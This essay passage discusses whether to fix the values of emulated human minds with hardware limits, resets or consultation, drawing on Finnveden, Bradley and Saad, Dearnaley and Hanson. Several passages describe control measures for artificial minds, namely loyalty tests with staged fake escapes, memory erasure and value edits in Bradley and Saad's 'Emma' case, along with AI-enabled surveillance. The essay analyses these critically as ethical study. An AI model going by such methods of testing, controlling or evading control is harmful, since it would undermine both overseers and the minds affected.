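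Assuming independence is also optimistic for copies of one person, because they share the same blind spots. Suppose that half of each copy's 1% risk comes from random experience, and the other half from the chance that the case contains an argument persuasive to all of them. A vote of three would then reduce the risk only to about 0.5%.

A flaw in the original is worse still, because every copy inherits it and voting among the copies can't remove it. If the scan left someone slightly too willing to obey authority, all 101 copies would have the same flaw, and error correction would preserve it for a billion years along with everything else. Copies of several people chosen for their different backgrounds would make better voters, but they would also disagree about what the institution's values were.

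### How long such an institution could last

An institution must also survive disasters and enemies if it is to last. Finnveden and colleagues think that natural events rarely threaten a whole civilisation, and that the main danger is from events that throw up enough dust to block the sun for a few years. An institution of digital minds could survive this with power stations that don't need sunlight.

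They address the threat of human enemies by assuming that the institution already has unchallenged economic and military power. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, which would make surveillance cheap. It might only need to watch people closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its control. An alien civilisation could still defeat it.

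The claim about millions of years therefore assumes that AGI exists and that researchers know how to give it the intended goals. Their methods could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid less stable competitors. The claim also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Cheap emulated workers who accepted resets might be able to do the work that Finnveden and colleagues give to AGI, but a single company with a few emulations could not get those powers to agree.

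Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less certain that minds which keep learning can stay loyal, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it by stagnating completely. They think a society that met no aliens could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years. They suggest at least a 20% probability that this is feasible.

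Small yearly risks make such periods very demanding. *Until the stars burn out*, a forum post about the duration of lock-in, uses a simple formula. If a locked-in state has a chance *k* of ending in any year, it lasts on average

*Y* = 1/*k* − 1 years.

With a yearly risk of one in a million, the institution would last 999,999 years on average. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in ten million. The post guesses, with about 50% confidence, that *k*, the yearly risk, would lie between one in 100,000 and one in a trillion. That range gives average lifetimes from 100,000 years to a trillion, so the guess excludes very little.

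Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution need not start with such a low risk. It could first make itself stable for a few decades, use that time to become stable for a few centuries, and continue from there. If the risk fell quickly enough, the institution could have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, just as a mind could if each change it made were much safer than the last.

### How these methods compare with a hardware block

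These methods differ in how much room they leave for personal growth. A blown fuse lets a person keep learning for as long as her chip lasts, and a gate with a total limit lets her learn until she reaches it. Weekly resets return her to the same state every week, so she cannot bring up a child, outgrow a prejudice or get over a death. Of the three alternatives, consulting a stored original restricts growth the least, because the people doing the work can keep changing as long as the original accepts their decisions.

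An emulated architect on gated hardware could remember every stage of a building that took her ten years, though the learning would use up some of her allowance. With resets, she would have to rely on notes she didn't remember writing. Such notes may be enough for checking invoices or guarding a door. Research and diplomacy depend more on judgement that is hard to write down, so an institution would need long-serving workers for those jobs and some way to supervise them.

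The clearest advantage of resets is that they depend less on measuring values. A gate needs a number for how far a mind has changed, and its designers must know *K*, the most that a person's values can move for each unit of change in her brain. Someone choosing a reset period needs to know only how much a person's values are likely to change in, say, a week, and people have plenty of experience of how others change over a week but none over a thousand years. The operators would still have to judge the saved state's values once, before copying it, and check that weeks in a virtual office affect people much as ordinary weeks do. Consultation needs no number, but it does need honest and competent briefings.

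If an attacker breaks the hardware that limits how an emulated person can change, she can go on changing for the rest of her life, but if an operator misses one reset, she drifts for an extra week and the next reset puts her back. However, resets work only while someone keeps performing them, whereas a hardware block is designed to hold without the operator's cooperation. An operator who finds that a worker becomes more profitable in her fifth week can stop resetting her, or save her in that state and use that copy as the new original.

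Designers could build the reset schedule into trusted hardware, along with a fingerprint of the approved state. The device would not run an emulated person past the end of her week or start her from any other state. It would have to allow some rewinding, which Christiano's trusted counter is meant to prevent, so the designers would have to make sure the operator could not use the rewinding to try many different threats on the same person.

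## Who may fix a person's values, and whether anyone should

The same hardware limit on value change could be acceptable for one emulated person and a serious wrong to another, depending on who decided to install it. A woman might ask for one before her scan because she fears how her values will change over a thousand years. A government might require one for everyone who wants to be uploaded. A company might build one into every copy it makes of a worker, without asking the copies.

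### Binding a later self

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Restricting your own later choices on purpose is called precommitment. Psychiatrists use a version of it, the "Ulysses contract", in which someone with a recurring illness authorises her doctors in advance to treat her even if she refuses during an episode.

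In both examples the refusal is temporary. Ulysses loses interest in the rocks once the ship has passed them, and the patient recovers and can say whether her doctors did right. People usually hold the same view before and after such a refusal, so whoever overrides them during it has the support of their earlier and later selves.

A person whose values drift may never return to their earlier ones. Parfit's young Russian, who signs away the estates he will inherit, expects his middle-aged self to disagree with him permanently. An emulated woman who fixes her values on the day of her scan may be binding a later self who objects for ten thousand subjective years. It is hard to see why her earlier decision should override the refusal of someone who has lived hundreds of times as long and knows what the hardware block makes her give up.

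She could reply that if the block works, her later self will probably still want it, because it will have kept her values close to those of the woman who asked for it. This fairly answers the charge that she is tyrannising a stranger. But her later self's agreement is no evidence that she chose well, because the block itself produced that agreement.

A gentler design might release her if she asked on ten separate occasions over a subjective year. Few people would object to this, and it would prevent an edit made on a bad day. It would not prevent slow drift, because a woman whose values had really changed would ask ten times. To prevent drift, the hardware would have to keep refusing her, and justifying that takes more than a single consent form she signed long ago.

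### Agreeing to something nobody has tried

*The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) describes a problem the philosopher L. A. Paul raised about decisions of this kind. Some experiences teach you what something is like when you could not have known beforehand, such as how durian tastes. Others change your values or another core part of you, as divorce or therapy can. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both. Under the usual theory of rational choice, you should pick the option with the highest expected value, but you don't know what a transformative experience will be like, and your present and future selves may value it differently.

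Uploading would almost certainly be transformative. A person who signs an agreement about her block before the scan knows least about life as software. If she waits until afterwards, she will know more, but she may already have begun to change, and she will depend on whoever runs her computer.

An emulated person could partly get around this by copying herself. She could start two copies, one with a block and one without, and ask each about her life after a subjective year. At 1,000 times human speed, she would have their reports within nine hours. The copies could tell her what each life was like, but each might recommend her own condition because it had shaped her, and the original would still have to decide whose opinion counted. She would also have obligations to both copies, since they would be people too.

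The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a way to combine the opinions. As Randell explains, he gives each past, present and possible future self a weight, multiplies each self's valuation by its weight, and adds up the results. Suppose that on the day of her scan a woman rates life with a block at 8 and life without one at 3. With the block, her future self still agrees and also says 8. Without it, her future self has different values and rates her own life at 9. If the present self has weight *w* and the future self has the rest, the totals are

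with a block: 8

without a block: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*.

The block scores higher if *w* is more than one sixth. But if she gives equal weight to every year of a thousand-year life, *w* is 0.001 and the open life scores higher, at 8.994 to 8. The answer depends almost entirely on how much weight she gives to people who will exist only if she leaves the block out.

Randell accepts much of Pettigrew's approach but doubts that he can measure the valuations. Pettigrew infers them from gambles. If someone is indifferent between a certain outcome and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best result, worth 10, and a 25% chance of the worst, worth 0, the certain outcome is worth 7.5 to her. Randell argues that this method fails where risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. Mountaineering without danger would be a different activity, and a teacher may be proud of still caring about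 her pupils partly because she could have become as jaded as her colleagues.

An emulated woman whose hardware guaranteed her loyalty to her friends could not take that kind of pride in it. I think this loss is real but modest, and that few people who seriously expected to stop caring about anyone would refuse the hardware because of it. Randell herself grants that teaching would be better if no teacher risked becoming uncaring.

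### A condition of being uploaded

A government that requires a block can justify it by the interests of people outside the computer as well as those of the person inside it. Biological citizens have not agreed to the risk of living beside emulated neighbours who might think 1,000 times faster than they do. States already attach conditions to dangerous activities, such as requiring pilots and surgeons to hold licences.

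The applicant's signature does less to justify the block than it seems to. Scanning destroys the brain, so many early applicants would probably be close to death, and someone whose only alternative to the block is death will sign almost anything. That lack of alternatives doesn't make the condition unfair, but the government has to defend it on its merits, not just point to the signature.

A hardware block also differs from a pilot's licence because it limits what a person may come to want, rather than what they do, and this includes wants that would harm nobody. The government could try to prevent only changes that weaken someone's restraint about hurting others, while allowing changes in taste, faith and temperament. But early hardware could probably offer only a broad limit that also prevented harmless changes.

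Before officials installed these hardware limits, they would have to choose whose values to preserve first, and that choice would cause a political dispute. In a forum discussion about emulating careful philosophical thinkers before anyone else, one participant objected that such people are disproportionately atheists. Religious citizens would have good reason to object if the hardware preserved those thinkers' values first.

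### Copies that never agreed

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an extreme hypothetical case of a company mistreating an emulation. The company, OpenMind, averages the brain scans of thousands of volunteers to build an emulation called Emma, and needs millions of subjective years of trial and error to make her coherent. Its engineers then test her in staged situations, including fake escapes. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They also give her a strong aversion to thinking about her own values.

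Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs in this story and argue that a maker would have to avoid or justify each one. They see a strong presumption against creating such minds until someone has worked out how to do that, though they don't claim it is impossible. Their argument doesn't assume that emulations are certainly conscious. They argue that even if there were only a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's, her treatment would need justification, given how many copies there are and how long each one runs.

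Not all ten wrongs apply to a hardware block, because it mostly restrains a person, while OpenMind mostly alters Emma. The table shows how the list applies to a gate that keeps a person within a fixed distance of her reference copy.

| Wrong | Whether the gate would commit it |
|---|---|
| Stunting | Yes. It limits her capacity to improve herself and revise her values. |
| Confinement | Yes. She cannot move to a computer without a gate. |
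| Surveillance | Partly. It examines her brain state every day, though it need not show anyone the result. |
| Disenfranchisement | Yes, if she has no say over the limit or who sets it. |
| Brainwashing | Only if it undoes learning that has taken her past the limit. |
| Destruction | Only if it stops her permanently at the limit. |
| Creation | Yes, for copies made to work under it, but not for someone who chose uploading for herself. |
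| Exploitation | Not directly, but a worker who cannot leave is easier to underpay. |
| Deception | No. Loyalty tests need deception, but the gate does not. |
| Infliction of suffering | Not directly. |

Stunting is the hardest to avoid, because it is the purpose of the hardware. Bradley and Saad argue that improving Emma's other abilities would not make up for it, since the company would still decide which parts of her may grow, and that letting her develop freely later would not excuse having prevented it before. They concede that a cautious maker would want to limit her capabilities as well as shape her values, in case the shaping had failed.

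A company would at least have to ask each copy whether it accepts the block, even if the person it scanned had agreed to it. Suppose a woman signs for a block, and the company scans her and starts 500 copies. The company could argue that the copies agreed too, because each wakes up remembering the signature and still holding the values that led her to sign. But she may have signed in return for a share of the copies' wages, while the copies do the work and live with the block.

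Asking them for consent may not settle the question. Bradley and Saad raise four difficulties about Emma's consent. First, her makers would need her consent before they began the process that produces it. Second, she would have to be well informed, although the tests depend on deceiving her. Third, treatment that harms someone mainly for other people's benefit requires especially strong evidence of consent, as when a person offers a kidney to a stranger. Fourth, her mind keeps changing, so her agreement at one time does not show that she agrees later. The first difficulty is less serious for someone scanned from a living person, since the company could ask that person.

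Copying would also let a company select for consent. It could explain the block to 1,000 copies in 1,000 different ways. If ten agreed, it could delete the rest and build its whole workforce from those ten. Every worker could then truthfully say she had consented, but her consent would mean almost nothing. An agreement the original signed before her scan, covering a stated number of copies on stated terms, would be better evidence of consent than anything the company could get from the copies afterwards.

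Makers might instead create people who are happy to be restrained. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to dive joyfully into the sun, which Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagined in an earlier paper. One objection to creating such a mind is that its makers give it no chance to reflect on its values and change them. An emulated person behind a gate could reflect as much as she liked, but might be unable to act on her conclusions.

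OpenMind cannot easily plead self-defence either, because it knowingly created the danger it claims to be guarding against. A government that requires volunteers to accept blocks has a stronger claim to self-defence, because the volunteers would create the risk by choosing to be uploaded, and its other citizens would not.

### The mutable values problem

The most developed case for constraint comes from Dearnaley's forum essays about AI. He imagines a superhuman AI whose goal is to give people whatever they value. Because human values depend partly on upbringing and culture, which such an AI would influence, it could meet its goal by changing what people value. He compares this to steering by a compass in a vehicle that has its own magnetic field. At present, inherited human nature limits how far culture can change our values. Genetic engineering and brain implants would remove that limit,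 and then nothing would hold human values in place. He calls this the mutable values problem.

An emulated person would face this problem from her first day, because her brain is already a file that can be edited. In Sotala's example, a woman edits herself into permanent bliss, approving every step towards a result she would have rejected at the start. A whole society could do the same. In a later post, Dearnaley puts the chance of such an outcome at roughly 50%, assuming that AI does what people want.

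His argument relies on how the chance of returning from a random walk falls as the number of dimensions grows. Someone who wanders at random along a line or over a flat grid is certain to return to her starting point eventually. The chance is only about 34% on a three-dimensional grid, and roughly 1 in 2*n* in *n* dimensions when *n* is large. Human values can vary in a great many ways, so a society whose values drift at random should not expect to return to the ones it started with.

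Slowing the movement only delays this. Dearnaley therefore considers adding a steady pull back towards a fixed point. Suppose random changes move a person's values by a typical distance *d* each subjective year, and something then removes a fraction *k* of her total distance from the start. Her typical distance levels off at

*d* / √(2*k* − *k*²).

With a pull of 1% a year, she would typically be about 7*d* away, however long she lives. Without it, she would typically be 32*d* away after a thousand years and 1,000*d* away after a million. A weak pull can therefore greatly reduce drift without imposing a sudden limit. But in an emulated brain it would mean weakening every new memory and conviction a little each year, which is closer to what OpenMind does to Emma than a simple limit would be.

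Dearnaley is uneasy about any anchor because it would favor the generation that happened to install it, including that generation's racism and sexism, and give the dead a permanent veto over their descendants. He considers averaging the values of everyone who has ever lived, but this would bring in even more prejudice from before modern science.

His tentative compromise is to anchor values to human nature as evolution could have shaped it. The AI would follow people's current values and consult their evolved instincts where those values left a choice open. It would disregard changes caused by addiction, trauma or lies. A genetic change to people's values would count only if the altered population could do at least as well as the old one in some natural habitat with Stone Age tools. Changes made with implants would hardly ever count.

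Dearnaley gives two examples of how his test would work. In the first, he supposes, for the sake of argument, that psychopathy is mainly genetic and affects 2% to 4% of people. If society edited it out, any psychopaths who reappeared could exploit everybody else, so the change would fail the test. The AI would have to keep giving weight to what the missing psychopaths would have wanted, which Dearnaley admits is inconvenient. In the second, engineers alter people so that they can dehumanise an enemy only if that enemy has dehumanised someone first. Such people could defend themselves against unaltered humans, so this change would pass.

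For emulated people, the compromise would do almost the opposite of a hardware block. An edit to a brain file resembles an implant much more than a gene, so an emulated woman could edit herself freely, but the AI would ignore the values she ended up with. In Bradley and Saad's terms, she would be disenfranchised but not stunted. The compromise would also need an aligned superhuman AI, which the hardware proposal is meant to do without.

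### Whether people approve of how they have changed

If people generally endorse the ways their values change, blocking those changes would deprive them of something good. The forum essayist who expected not to scheme against the original as a faster copy thinks people usually do endorse them. A sceptical reader guessed that about 70% of this apparent approval was close to a tautology, since people judge their new values by those same values. The reader guessed that another 20% came from a habit of justifying past decisions, and that only 10% reflected changes the earlier self would have approved of in advance.

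The reader gave the example of a child of four or five, who would want their adult self to spend far more on sweets and toys. The essayist replied that they had wanted to play with swords at that age and still did, and that values settle down once people grow up. The reader agreed that values become steadier but could easily imagine being horrified by a version of themselves after centuries of drift.

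Emulation would let researchers test this. They could save a copy of a volunteer every ten years, start the copies later, tell each one what the volunteer had since become, and ask whether she approved. If most of them approved, the reader's 10% would be far too low. The copies might disapprove only because they knew too little, so the researchers would have to brief them carefully.

Until then, people have to guess what earlier generations would say. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a conversation about this between Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thinks an average ancient Greek or Egyptian brought to the present would get over the shock and see much of value in it. He thinks most would, on reflection, also endorse our attitudes, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson replies that better health and housing should not count, because they are gains in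 power and not changes in values. He says many ancients would be appalled that we have abandoned their gods, talk back to authority, and put romance before family duty.

Hanson adds that argument seldom changes people's values, and that people mostly adapt to the world around them. If he is right, an ancient Egyptian who came to approve of modern life after living it for ten years might only have adjusted to it. His approval would then be weak evidence that our values are better.

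Slavery is the most powerful example against a block. A slave owner uploaded in 1800, with himself as the reference copy, could have kept rejecting any edit that would have made him an abolitionist. He could have learned better from experience, but only within his limit. Biological societies also change because old people die and younger ones replace them, whereas an emulated slave owner might still be voting today. People alive now surely have moral blind spots too, and a critic doesn't need to identify them to worry that a block would preserve them.

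A defender of hardware limits can reply that drift does not tend to correct mistakes. Mowshowitz points out that most possible rearrangements of the world would be bad, and most possible rearrangements of a conscience presumably would be too. Blocking changes in values would do far more harm if most of those changes came from reflection than if most came from employers and chance.

One of Dearnaley's critics proposes avoiding this drawback by fixing only what people want for its own sake. Their other desires would still change as they learned new facts. For example, a racist who had always valued the happiness of anyone he considered fully human could begin to care about the happiness of people he despised, once he met them and found that he had been wrong about them. Dearnaley answers that most people cannot sort their desires this way, and that they also pay to change basic ones, as when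 they take Ozempic to feel less hungry. In Lantz's account of a conversation between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace, Hanson similarly says that people don't know whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that values are malleable by nature and that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways. Builders of AI therefore need to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. The same would apply to the builders of a hardware block, but a simple limit on how far values can drift is designed only to avoid the first failure.

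If the legitimacy of a change depends partly on how it came about, no measurement of the finished brain can show whether the change was legitimate. For example, two copies of a man might both be afraid of strangers. One spends a year getting to know his neighbours and loses his fear. Their employer wants another salesman, so he has an engineer write the same changes into the second copy overnight, without telling him. The two men now have the same brain state *s* and the same reference copy *r*, so *D*(*r*, *s*) is the same for both.

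A gate could check some of the history instead. The trusted counter already signs every input, so the hardware could block an edit unless the person had requested it herself, received an account of its effects, and waited a month. It could also keep her earlier state in case she wanted to go back. These rules would stop the overnight edit, but they would not detect that an employer had threatened to stop paying for her computer unless she requested the edit. They would also miss changes that needed no edit, such as the effect of listening to a single preacher for fifty years.

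To catch unfair influences on Emma, someone would have to examine her conversations and decide which influences were fair. That would be much more intrusive than measuring her brain daily, and would give whoever did it great power over what she could come to believe. OpenMind's engineers delete Emma's belief that humans should not dominate AI, and they could easily describe this as correcting an illegitimate drift. A government could describe suppressing dissent the same way. Bradley and Saad imagine OpenMind preparing special editions of Emma for totalitarian regimes.

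Splitting the controller's key among several parties would not help if they all agreed that some unpopular opinion was a malfunction. The chip with the blown fuse avoids this danger, but it also prevents repairs.

### Hanson on partiality towards our own kind

Hanson doubts that anyone should try to keep later minds similar to ours. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that our descendants would have very different values even without AI. Human cultures are highly plastic and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming.

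*2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* adds that faster change makes conflict between generations worse, because people live to see more powerful successors whose values they dislike. Emulated people running much faster than biological ones would take this to an extreme.

He still thinks resisting would be a mistake. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that AIs will be our descendants because we are giving them human culture, including friendship, music and law, and that natural selection favours instincts to help descendants, however strange those descendants are. He compares people who fear AI to someone who would ban leaving Earth in case space dwellers one day outnumbered those who stayed. Since everyone is still on Earth, the space dwellers would be that person's descendants as much as anyone's. Emulated people fit this argument better than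 AIs do, because they begin as copies of human brains.

In their conversation, Grace objects that if leaving home changes your descendants until you see nothing of value in them, their wealth is no comfort. Hanson questions whether they would be so unrecognisable, and says that our ancestors took the same risk with us. He also asks what exactly she wants to preserve. Someone who loves a particular song might accept its disappearance if people still enjoyed hip hop, or the end of hip hop if they still had music, or even the end of music if they had something similarly difficult and expressive. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replies that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

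I think Grace has the stronger argument here. The fact that natural selection favours something is not by itself a reason to want it. Preferring kindness to cruelty also differs from preferring Earth to space, because a mother who hopes her son won't become cruel is not simply taking her own side. But Hanson's question about where to stop is serious for the builders of a block, who would have to answer it with a number.

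*Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values*, a reply to Hanson, distinguishes irreversible change from loss of influence, both of which partiality might protect against. The distinction helps with emulated people. Someone who objects only that others will outnumber her is asking for a larger share of the future, and it is not obvious that she deserves one. Someone who fears that a whole way of caring will vanish for good has a better complaint, but society could meet it without putting a block in every computer. It would be enough for some people to volunteer for one, or for archives to keep early copies for later generations to consult. Dearnaley says he too would worry less if separate branches of humanity drifted in different directions, since some might keep what others lost.

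Hanson also appeals to fairness. In Lantz's paraphrase, he asks why we shouldn't let our descendants choose what they become, as we want to choose for ourselves. This is a strong argument against forbidding emulated people to change. But in the economy Hanson forecasts, employers and investors would do much of the choosing. If a firm edits away a clerk's wish for children, she has not chosen what she became. Fairness to her would favour hardware that blocked other people's edits but carried out the changes she asked for. Such hardware would still leave her free to drift as far as she liked.
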